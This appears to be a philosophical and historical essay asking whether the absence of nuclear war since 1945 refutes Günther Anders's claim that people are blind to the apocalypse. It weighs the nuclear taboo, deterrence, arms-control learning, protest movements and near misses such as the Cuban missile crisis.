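# Whether decades without nuclear war refute the diagnosis of apocalypse blindness

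## What Anders meant by apocalypse blindness, and the argument from survival

In 1956 the philosopher Günther Anders argued that people can build weapons able to end humanity but cannot imagine, feel or fear that end in proportion to its size. He called this incapacity apocalypse blindness. In the eighty-one years since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war. One could object that people as blind as Anders described ought to have had a nuclear war by now. Whether this objection holds depends on what he meant by blindness and on why no such war has happened.

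Anders (1902–1992) grew up in Germany as Günther Stern, the son of the psychologist William Stern. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, supervised his doctorate at Freiburg, and Martin Heidegger and Ernst Cassirer also taught him, according to *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. He was married for some years to the philosopher Hannah Arendt. He fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, moved to the United States three years later and settled in Vienna in 1950, where he made his name as a critic of mechanisation and an opponent of nuclear weapons (Dawsey, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, 2026). He published close to thirty books (Müller and Mellor, *Utopia Inverted*, 2019). Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced Christopher John Müller's translation of his best-known book, the first in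 English, from the University of Minnesota Press.

The essay on the bomb is the last of the four in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (Anders, 1956). In it, Anders divides history into three ages and gives each a motto: all people are mortal, all people can be killed, humanity as a whole can be killed. In earlier ages, a dying person could count on a human world that would go on and remember. The bomb threatens that world too, and with it everyone's past. Anders adds that people misjudge the bomb as soon as they call it a weapon, because a weapon is a means to an end, and the smallest effect of a nuclear war would be larger than any political or military purpose for starting one.

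### The Promethean gap

Anders's main explanation for why people who know all this stay calm is what he calls the Promethean gap (some translators write "Promethean gradient"), the distance between what people can make and do and what they can imagine, feel and answer for. He named it after Prometheus, the Titan who gave people fire in Greek myth.

Anders begins by claiming that the human faculties of making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility each have a limit, beyond which they no longer register an increase. These limits lie far apart, and people can extend their making and thinking at will, their imagination much less, and their feeling hardly at all. He therefore argues throughout his writing on the bomb that we can murder thousands, perhaps picture ten dead, and mourn or repent one at most. A year later, in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he raised the number of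 people we can destroy without difficulty to a hundred thousand and left the other two numbers unchanged.

Anders concedes that the unevenness probably has biological uses, since each faculty has its own work to do, and he does not regard it as a defect in itself. It becomes a problem, in his view, when the faculties drift so far apart that they no longer deal with the same object. His example is a bomber pilot who was asked by an interviewer what he had been thinking about during the flight, and replied that he could not stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

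Anders turns this psychological observation into a reason for expecting disaster. Pity, dread and the thought of later remorse ordinarily hold people back from killing, but only when they can picture the deed. A person about to destroy a city cannot picture it as he could the killing of one man, so he feels less inhibition. Anders writes, "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, an English essay for the magazine *Dissent*, he applied the same reasoning to the mass exterminations under Hitler, which he thought possible precisely because they exceeded the moral imagination of the people who carried them out.

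Anders calls it indisputable that we know what an atomic war would bring, so by apocalypse blindness he does not mean a lack of information. He separates knowing from grasping, and says that this kind of knowledge is closer to ignorance than to understanding. Some people, he says, even cry "I know, I know!" so as not to have to know any more. Proof that a president had read the casualty estimates would therefore not refute him, because it would show only knowledge, which he already grants.

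Anders makes no exception for leaders. He thinks the commander-in-chief grasps the apocalypse no better than the infantryman, and the president no better than the miner, so control over it lies with people who are incompetent to hold it. In Müller's translation, which Dawsey quotes, "Nobody is immune." Anders still holds the powerful responsible. He objects to the phrase "the suicide of humanity" because it spreads the blame over everyone and excuses the few who command the weapons. Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, nevertheless finds the diagnosis too general, because placing the failure in the human constitution leaves class conflict and the pursuit of profit out of the explanation. The generality also makes the diagnosis open to counterexamples. If some leaders in a crisis did feel the scale of what they were about to do, Anders's claim that leaders are no exception is false, whatever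 the rest of their societies felt.

### An age without fear

Writers of the 1950s often called their time an "age of anxiety". Anders accepted the label for the years of dictatorship, camps and burning cities, but rejected it for the decade that followed. He wrote that everyone now talked about fear but hardly anyone talked out of fear. He found less of it than an influenza epidemic would cause, and proposed calling the period the age of inability to fear. He saw the alarm among scientists as an exception, and denied that the organised campaigns against atomic weapons proved that millions of people dreaded the end.

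Anders's evidence for the diagnosis is thin. He relied on people he had met, newspapers and stories such as the pilot's, not on a survey. His standard is also very high. He wrote in *Reflections on the H Bomb* that adequate fear would "paralyze us or keep us in a continual state of alarm". By that standard, anyone who worries about the bomb but still goes to work is blind, and it is hard to say what behaviour could count against the diagnosis. A fair test has to use a lower standard, such as whether thinking about what nuclear weapons do to people changed anyone's decisions.

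### The causes he names

Anders considers the Promethean gap part of human nature, but he also attributes apocalypse blindness to causes in modern history. Of these, he discusses belief in progress at most length. Several generations had grown up expecting history to improve by itself and without end, so they did not conceive of it ending badly. Anders thinks people kept facing the future this way even after they stopped believing in progress. By contrast, Christians who expected judgement and hell had at least practised fearing something greater than their own death.

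He also blames the division of labour. Using the bomb would be split into so many steps, among so many offices, that in the end nobody would have done it. Each specialist sees only one step, performs it conscientiously and finds nothing wrong. Anders quotes a proverb from Molussia, a country he made up: "Dirt divided by a thousand is clean." He argues that people who cannot influence something soon stop taking it in, and gives the example of the thousands of Germans who probably knew of the extermination installations and lived on as though they did not.

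The division of labour produces a habit that Anders calls the "competence-craze", the conviction that every problem belongs to some body of experts. On this view, the bomb belongs to politicians and the military. Other people may not meddle in it, and they soon feel that they need not, since somebody qualified is doing the worrying for them. Anders replies that no one is more competent than anyone else when the end of the world is at stake, and that everyone has the same right and duty to raise a warning.

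Two passages in the 1956 essay bear on how to read the years since. Discussing organisations, Anders concludes that nothing stands in the way of producing and using the bomb, because the number of participants and the complexity of the apparatus make prevention impossible. That comes close to a prediction, though one without a date. Later he asks his readers to stretch their imagination and feeling by deliberate exercise until these match what they can do. He did not know whether anyone could manage it. As far as he could tell, then, the blindness might be curable, so someone could hold that he was right about 1956 and that people later overcame it.

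### The record since 1945

Since Nagasaki, states have kept building nuclear weapons but have not used them in war. World stockpiles rose to more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, mainly because Washington and Moscow dismantled retired weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the total at 12,187 in January 2026, with about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. SIPRI expects the decline to reverse in the coming years as dismantling slows and new weapons are deployed faster.

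Nine states have nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) cites figures from the same yearbook showing that about 4,012 warheads were with operational forces at the start of 2026, with between 2,100 and 2,200 of them on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nuclear-armed states still fight one another. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

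New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades, and mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time and that Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that would include China. Negotiations had still not begun at the end of September, and a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

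On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the same sentence in 1985, as Croucher (2026) pointed out with some scorn in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Anders's distinction applies here, because the three leaders plainly know that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but repeating a sentence that governments have used for forty-one years cannot show whether they grasp it.

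### The argument from survival

The objection to Anders has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the people who held nuclear weapons, and the publics behind them, had been apocalypse-blind, there would probably have been a nuclear war by now.
2. There has been no nuclear war.
3. So they were probably not apocalypse-blind, and Anders was wrong.

Anders's own claims support the opening premise. He holds that inhibitions shrink as deeds grow larger, and that nothing stands in the way of using the bomb. Anyone who believes him should therefore be surprised by eight decades without nuclear war.

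The word "probably" makes the argument weaker than it looks, because unlikely things happen. Its strength depends on how much likelier peace was among people who understood the danger than among people who did not. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and that societies that saw the danger had an 80 percent chance of getting through the period, while blind ones had only 20 percent. Survival then moves the odds to four to one that people saw the danger. If blind societies had a 70 percent chance instead, the odds move only to eight to seven, and the reader has learned almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but the dispute is largely about which pair is closer to the truth.

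Those who think people did understand the danger accept both premises. But they still need evidence of that understanding other than the peace itself. Otherwise, they are merely restating the conclusion.

Those who credit luck for the absence of nuclear war argue that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They say that blind societies may well have been likely to have such a war, and that ours escaped it. They cite near misses, such as false alarms or crises at sea, which could have led to nuclear use. The more near misses there were, and the closer they came, the less we can infer about anyone's insight from the outcome.

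Another group denies that blindness would probably have led to war. Their best-known explanation for the peace is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit him. For such a threat to restrain a leader, he only has to see that he would lose his capital, his army or his office, so it can work even if he is as unable to imagine the end of humanity as Anders thought.

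Anders would accept that there has been no nuclear war but deny that this settles anything, because he regarded survival as only a reprieve. He also gave no one credit for not using the bomb. He allowed that it would be unfair not to mention that the Americans had used it only verbally in the years when they alone had it. But he would not praise them for this, since he saw no achievement in not murdering people one could have murdered. In his view, they had used the bomb throughout those years as a standing means of blackmail.

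## The case that restraint shows understanding

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) called six decades without nuclear war a "stunning achievement" or, failing that, stunning good fortune. He recalled that the novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling credited much of the peace to a convention, a shared expectation that nuclear weapons are different from all others and that states do not use them.

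American leaders at first resisted this convention. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council in February 1953 that the United States should "break down this false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. Two years later Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". But in September 1964 President Johnson told the public, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," and added that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years". In Schelling's reading of the speech, Johnson regarded those years as an investment that a single use would destroy.

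He also finds evidence in military budgets. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a war certain to turn nuclear. The Kennedy administration was pressing NATO to build up conventional forces for the same reason. He considers this a real form of arms control, even though Moscow never acknowledged it.

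Some of the people Schelling describes thought it obvious that the ban should cover even a nuclear weapon smaller than the largest conventional bomb, and that anyone who had to ask why would not understand the answer. Others argued that once an army had used even a small nuclear weapon, nobody could count on stopping the escalation. The difference matters for Anders because the second view requires at least some thought about the catastrophe of a general nuclear war, while a person could hold the first without thinking about it at all.

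### What would count against Anders

Restraint counts against Anders only if it came from grasping what nuclear weapons do to people. A general who saved his bombs because he had too few, or a president who feared losing an ally or an election, was calculating losses, and Anders never denied that people can do that. It is therefore most useful to examine how leaders explained their restraint in cases where they had the weapons, a military reason to use them and little fear of nuclear retaliation.

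Schelling concedes that his examples of non-use all involve opponents without nuclear weapons, and he attributes the mutual restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union to the prospect of retaliation. By this test, then, the best evidence of moral restraint comes from wars that put humanity's survival at risk only indirectly. Fear of retaliation can always explain more simply why the two superpowers held back in the confrontation that could have ended humanity.

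Careful handling of the weapons is not enough to show understanding either. In *The Philosopher and the Practitioner* (Inference, 2019), a reply to two critics of deterrence, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argues that the safeguards against accidental use have worked, and that the exceptional care of the tens of thousands of people in charge of the weapons best explains why they have not been used. He may be right about the care, but Anders already expected specialists to be conscientious about their own tasks.

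### The nuclear taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald searched American records for decisions that deterrence could not explain. She defines the nuclear taboo as a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She separates this belief from the fact of non-use, since otherwise the taboo would only rename what she wants to explain.

Deterrence cannot restrain a state whose opponent has no means to retaliate. Yet the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945 while it had a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead, or later in Vietnam. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without them. When states without nuclear weapons attacked states that had them, as China did in Korea, they may even have counted on this restraint. Tannenwald argues that an explanation of this record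 is incomplete without the nuclear taboo, but does not claim that the taboo explains most of it.

She distinguishes several effects of a norm, two of which matter here. The taboo has a regulative effect when a leader wants to use the bomb but holds back because others would condemn him. It has a constitutive effect when leaders think of their country as one that does not do such things, so they hardly consider the option. From a regulative effect we learn something about the people whose condemnation the leader feared, but not whether he understood anything himself.

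The nuclear taboo did not exist in August 1945. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and traces how opinion changed. Protest movements and states without nuclear weapons pressed for a ban. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, joined them to discredit an American advantage, and the communist-led World Peace Council collected 500 million signatures for its Stockholm petition of 1950. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction".

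Individual leaders and habit also contributed. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He later refused to give the military custody of the bombs. Each year without nuclear use, whatever the reason, made non-use more customary.

Propaganda and habit can sustain a norm among people who have never pictured a nuclear war. Truman's remark is better evidence of understanding, but he made it after receiving reports and photographs of what the bomb had done, and Anders claimed that people cannot picture such an act beforehand. Stronger evidence against Anders is that Dulles, the American secretary of state, was complaining about a taboo in 1953, three years before Anders published his account of an age unable to fear. Enough people already felt revulsion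 at the bomb that Dulles saw that revulsion as an obstacle.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950 and threatened American and allied forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb the year before but could do little to the United States with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless advised against using atomic weapons. They had few bombs and wanted them for Europe, they saw few useful targets in Korea, and they feared that an indecisive result would make the threat of using them less effective elsewhere. These reasons don't suggest that the Chiefs were overwhelmed by the thought of mass death. However, Tannenwald notes that officers who favoured using the bomb tended to find good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it tended to find none, so reluctance to use it may have shaped the military judgement.

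Truman gave a moral reason for his restraint, recalling later that he could not bring himself to order "the slaughter of 25,000,000" when some of his generals pressed him to bomb China's cities. Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, did not share this reluctance. His National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons seven times that spring, and Dulles complained that world opinion made their use impossible. In May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China that included atomic weapons. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so Eisenhower never had to decide. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo gave the negotiations time by preventing a casual resort to the bomb.

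Vietnam is a better test, because the United States lost the war. It had plenty of warheads and suitable targets, including ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little influence, though officials worried about a wider war with China. Robert McNamara, their secretary of defence, said in 1997 that nuclear use had been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable".

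In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, presented some hypothetical designs to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles, so the target would suffer only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners rejected them all. Cohen concluded that for them "it was not really the nature of the effects that counted", only the fact of a nuclear explosion. Tannenwald rightly takes this as evidence of how strong the taboo had become. But the planners were objecting to a category of weapon even where the usual horrors were absent. Some of them may have had the catastrophe in mind, because they feared that any nuclear explosion would lead to others, but Cohen's account doesn't establish whether they did.

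By the 1991 Gulf War, senior American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush decided beforehand that he would not retaliate with them even if Iraq used chemical weapons. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." The war is a weak test of restraint, because American commanders did not need nuclear weapons to win. It also shows that the taboo can divert attention from suffering. The coalition destroyed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and vast numbers of civilians died of disease and shortages of food, water and medical care. Tannenwald suggests that a taboo on one kind of weapon can make other, equally destructive methods seem legitimate. Anders was writing about people's inability to respond to the scale of what they do, and a rule against one type of weapon does not remove that inability.

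### A tradition based on reputation

T. V. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, prefers to call the restraint a tradition because he doubts that the word "taboo" fits. Most people do not discuss whether to commit incest or cannibalism, and the law punishes those who do either, but nuclear states write strategies for using their weapons and have considered using them in many crises.

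In Paul's account, people realise how horrendous the effects of nuclear weapons are, so a government expects serious damage to its reputation if it uses them against a state that has none. Paul calls the restraint that this fear produces self-deterrence. Once several governments have held back, the next one has even more to lose because it would also be breaking a precedent. He treats reputation as the main cause and thinks moral belief became mixed with it over time. He also calls the tradition of non-use partly invented, because it served the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted other states to accept their monopoly and forgo nuclear weapons.

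On this explanation, the leader who decides whether to use nuclear weapons does not have to be horrified by their use, as long as he knows that others would be. The restraint is also conditional, as Paul (2010) stresses in *Taboo or tradition?*. Nuclear states can abandon a tradition of non-use if circumstances push them to, and Paul thought the United States, Russia, Britain and France had already weakened it by widening the conditions under which they might use the weapons.

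### What governments learned after Cuba

Changes in how Washington and Moscow dealt with each other are further evidence of understanding. Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, examined what the two governments had learned about the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. He found that the governments had learned more in some areas than in others. He also found that this learning and the growth of security regimes, the rules and expectations that constrain what each side does, affected each other.

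Nye cites a study of organisations by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who distinguish single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects its methods, from double-loop learning, in which it also revises its aims. A government that fits better locks to its warheads has improved its methods, but one that decides nuclear war can no longer serve any policy has given up an aim, which is much closer to what Anders thought people incapable of. Nye's Soviet example is General Talenskii, who wrote in 1965 that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than the idea of thermonuclear war as an instrument of politics. Anders had made almost the same point nine years earlier, when he denied that the bomb was a means to any end. But the Soviet military as a whole had not learned this, since a lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that rejecting the possibility of victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

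The longest chain of learning starts with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Urgent messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took so long to arrive that the delay risked catastrophe, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Kennedy proposed a direct link, and the two governments set up the hotline in June 1963. In a speech at American University that month, he called for a test ban and disarmament, and said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and a nuclear war. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), the most successful effort in history to reduce nuclear dangers began with the crisis.

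In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, which both superpowers continued. As The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* explains, some American scientists doubted that seismographs could detect small explosions, and Soviet leaders resisted the inspections that the United States demanded. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five that already had them could keep them for the time being and promised to pursue complete disarmament. The two superpowers may have understood how dangerous a world of many nuclear states would be, but the treaty also protected their advantage.

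In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and long-range missiles. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) records that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated the Soviet SS-20 missiles and the American Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles. By then Soviet aims had changed. Khrushchev had often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, Mikhail Gorbachev held that security between the two powers could only be "mutual". The entry adds that he stopped Soviet underground tests from 1985 to 1987 and let American scientists bring seismic equipment close to Soviet nuclear sites. This is the best example of double-loop learning in the chain, since Gorbachev gave up an advantage without first securing anything in return.

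The later cuts are harder to interpret. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery systems, which was far more than deterrence required, according to The Cipher Brief. Leaders unconcerned about the danger would have had less reason to negotiate such limits or cut their stockpiles so steeply. But retiring old weapons also saves money, and the two largest arsenals could still destroy both countries.

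### What protest changed

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Confronting the Bomb* that the largest social movement of modern times curbed the arms race and helped to prevent nuclear war. He draws on the files of peace organisations, formerly secret government records, and interviews with activists and officials. The movement grew quickly after Anders's essay appeared. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* recounts that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had already issued a public warning, that scientists from both sides of the iron curtain began to meet at the Pugwash conferences, and that campaigns against the bomb began in Britain, the United States, Japan, West Germany and elsewhere.

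Governments paid attention to public opposition to nuclear weapons. Eisenhower told Dulles in 1958 that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed his policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation. At a Wilson Center event on the last volume of his history of the antinuclear movement, Wittner reported that administrations from Carter to Reagan had continuously monitored the movement's size and mood. Carter's administration shelved its plans for the neutron bomb, designed to kill by radiation with less damage to buildings, after an antinuclear reaction. The bomb's opponents were thinking ahead to catastrophe. Schelling recalls their main argument was that so small a weapon would tempt commanders to use it and so open the way to larger ones.

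A plan from the Vietnam War shows how difficult it is to connect protest with fear of nuclear war. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and a few associates prepared Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on the main supply passes. Nixon cancelled it after huge demonstrations that October, and his memoirs suggest that worldwide anger at escalation had undermined his plans. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained from using tactical nuclear weapons if he could have kept their use secret. Protest very probably changed Nixon's decision, but the demonstrators opposed the war in Vietnam and knew nothing of the secret plan, so their marches do not show what they felt about the bomb.

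Wittner's critics accept part of his argument. At the same Wilson Center event, a commentator named Patterson replied that most top leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear policy and that the movement was only one of several important influences on them. *An Intellectual Activist*, a review in New Politics, agrees that concern about public opinion restrained Washington in Korea and Vietnam, where it faced no threat of retaliation, but says Wittner sometimes overstates the movement's successes. Waging Nonviolence (2017), which interviewed him, describes the movement as pulling leaders "with little moral compunction" back from the brink. If that is accurate, Wittner's thesis shows that Anders underestimated the public, but not that he was wrong about the people in command.

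### Expired treaties and the role of fear

If arms control treaties are evidence of understanding, their disappearance looks like evidence that the understanding has gone. The United States withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. One reply is that the restraint never depended on treaties. Schelling's example, the conventional build-up in Europe, involved no written agreement, and no state has used a nuclear weapon since the treaties lapsed. This is a fair point about non-use, but anyone who makes it can no longer offer the treaties as strong evidence against Anders.

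Another reply is that governments learn and then forget. "Governments learn slowly", Nye (2011) writes in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, and the officials who learned from the 1962 crisis have left. Responsible Statecraft complained in 2022 that those then in charge were reading out their predecessors' talking points while they waited for a better assignment. Nuclear states have also had different experiences to learn from. In *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, Tannenwald (2021) finds the taboo weak in Pakistan and at risk in India. On this view, Anders could be wrong about Kennedy or Gorbachev but right about their successors.

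Sceptics also object that the treaties followed frights, and that a frightened leader may be thinking only of his own country. The hotline and the test ban came within a year of the Cuban crisis. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all suspended nuclear tests in 1958, before the crisis, although Moscow resumed them in 1961. Fear is also an odd objection to raise on Anders's behalf, since he said that people had lost the ability to fear the bomb. *Back from the Brink*, an Emory University honours thesis on Khrushchev, concludes that policymakers are most likely to rethink their core beliefs after a formative event such as the Cuban crisis. If fear led Kennedy and Khrushchev to change their policies, they were less blind in 1963 than Anders had thought possible in 1956.

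Still, they learned these lessons after the Cuban missile crisis, so the lessons cannot explain why it did not become a nuclear war. In October 1962 they had no hotline, no test ban and no agreed rules for such a crisis.

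## The case that survival was luck, and how near the near misses were

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, later attributed its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck". Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, names other insiders who credited luck, including Nikolai Leonov, who was responsible for Cuba at the KGB, General Lee Butler, the last commander of the US Strategic Air Command, and McNamara, who had argued against the idea until late in his life. If they were right, the argument from survival is much weaker, because luck can save people who are blind to the danger as easily as people who see it.

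### What Pelopidas means by luck

Remarks like Acheson's are hard to test. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, tries to make them precise enough for historians to check. He defines nuclear luck as the role that factors outside anyone's control, or failures of control, played in avoiding nuclear use. Failures of control include cases that ended well because somebody or something did not do as intended, such as when an officer departed from his instructions.

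The absence of a nuclear explosion does not prove that anyone was in control. Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in war* describes two drivers who behave identically, but only one does serious harm. The other driver's clean record is no evidence that he drives well, and we would have to watch him drive to find out. Pelopidas told CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, that he first separates cases where perfect control explains the outcome from those that required something else, which he counts as luck. He then sorts the lucky cases into types and looks for evidence in archives and interviews.

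This way of dividing the cases favours his conclusion. Engineers who expect parts to fail install several safeguards, so that the second catches what the first lets through. When the second safeguard works, control is imperfect, but it would be odd to call the result luck.

It was luck that the officers in these stories were on duty, even if their good judgement wasn't luck, as their admirers sometimes object. Their character explains only what they did on shift, and they were on shift because of a duty roster. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack in 1983, thought so too. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said, in a remark quoted by Weiner in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*.

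Governments trust their control over nuclear weapons, which is puzzling if luck mattered so much. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, attributes this overconfidence to three failures to learn from research on how far anyone can predict or control a nuclear crisis. He disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders and therefore deter them. He also worries about memory of the Cuban crisis, because the last of its leading participants had died by then. His main example is France, where he found some of the sources of overconfidence in an especially acute form. The European Leadership Network's *Remembering the Cuban missile crisis with humility* similarly warns against the illusion that everyone in 1962 was aware of being vulnerable to nuclear attack, and Anders would have expected this lack of awareness.

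### Why an accident need not become a war

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, asked what, other than luck, determines whether an accident or false alarm leads to war. He began by insisting that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A flock of seagulls on a radar screen can lead to war only if a leader decides to act on it, and Schelling wanted to know what would push a leader to do so.

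His answer was the advantage of striking first. A leader who believes that an enemy attack will destroy his missiles on the ground has only minutes to use them, so he cannot wait to find out whether a warning is real. Knowing that his enemy is under the same pressure gives him another reason to hurry. If his forces can survive an attack, because they are in submarines or hardened silos, he loses little by waiting for better evidence, and his enemy, knowing this, has less reason to hurry too.

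Schelling distinguished between forces that are prone to accidents and forces that are prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers constantly in the air may cause more crashes, but a surprise attack cannot destroy them all, so a president has less reason to react hastily to an ambiguous signal. On this account, survival depended a good deal on engineering and budgets, and anyone who credits luck has to show that a leader came close to deciding to launch, not just that a machine broke down.

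Weiner complicates the case for luck by pointing to *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling explained that a threat to start a suicidal war could be credible if it left something to chance. The threatener only has to enter a situation in which neither side can be sure of stopping, rather than promise to destroy himself. If deterrence works this way, some loss of control is part of the policy, so the luck Pelopidas insists on and the deterrence others credit for the peace are not fully separate explanations.

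### From luck to blindness

If survival was luck, it doesn't refute Anders, but it doesn't show that he was right either, since people who understood the danger perfectly could also have been lucky. To support his diagnosis, one must also show that people mistook their luck for skill. On several occasions control over nuclear weapons failed and chance prevented the worst, yet most officials and citizens believe the system has worked. Their confidence in the face of a danger they have misjudged can be called a form of blindness. It resembles what Anders called the competence-craze, the belief that somebody qualified is taking care of the bomb. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who teaches at Stanford, drew on Anders in a 2019 review for *Inference* of *The Doomsday Machine*, the memoir of the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg. He wrote that to Ellsberg the world seemed to have remained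 "blind to apocalypse".

A mistaken belief about the reliability of warning systems is a factual error, which better information can correct. By apocalypse blindness, Anders meant that people cannot feel what they already know. A general who knew the exact false alarm rate could still be blind in that sense, while an overconfident one might lie awake picturing burning cities. Overconfidence gives Anders's diagnosis more limited support, by explaining why so few people feel any need to imagine what would happen if the safeguards failed. It does so only if the safeguards really did come close to failing, which depends on the individual cases.

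### October 1962

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, the best-known list of such cases, published by the London think tank Chatham House. They attribute five at least partly to escalating conflicts, including the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and two confrontations between India and Pakistan, and only a few to faulty equipment or a misplaced exercise tape. They exclude accidents with weapons. Their main findings are that individuals, often disobeying protocol, "saved the day" on several occasions, and that inadvertent use is more likely than was widely thought.

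Four of the thirteen date from the Cuban missile crisis and the weeks after it. According to the Wilson Center's *Retrospective Illusions?*, Pelopidas finds three types of evidence for luck in that crisis: leaders lacked information or had false information, nuclear weapons were not fully safe, and presidents had limited control over them. There are good examples of the first and last. Kennedy and his advisers did not know that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already operational, or that Soviet submarines nearby carried nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. The same day, another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory near Alaska. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear missiles.

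The closest call that day was on the submarine B-59, one of four that the Soviet Union had sent towards Cuba, each with a single nuclear torpedo. American destroyers located it and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface, not knowing it had a nuclear weapon. The batteries were almost flat, the heat inside was extreme and the crew had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled forty years later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was also aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

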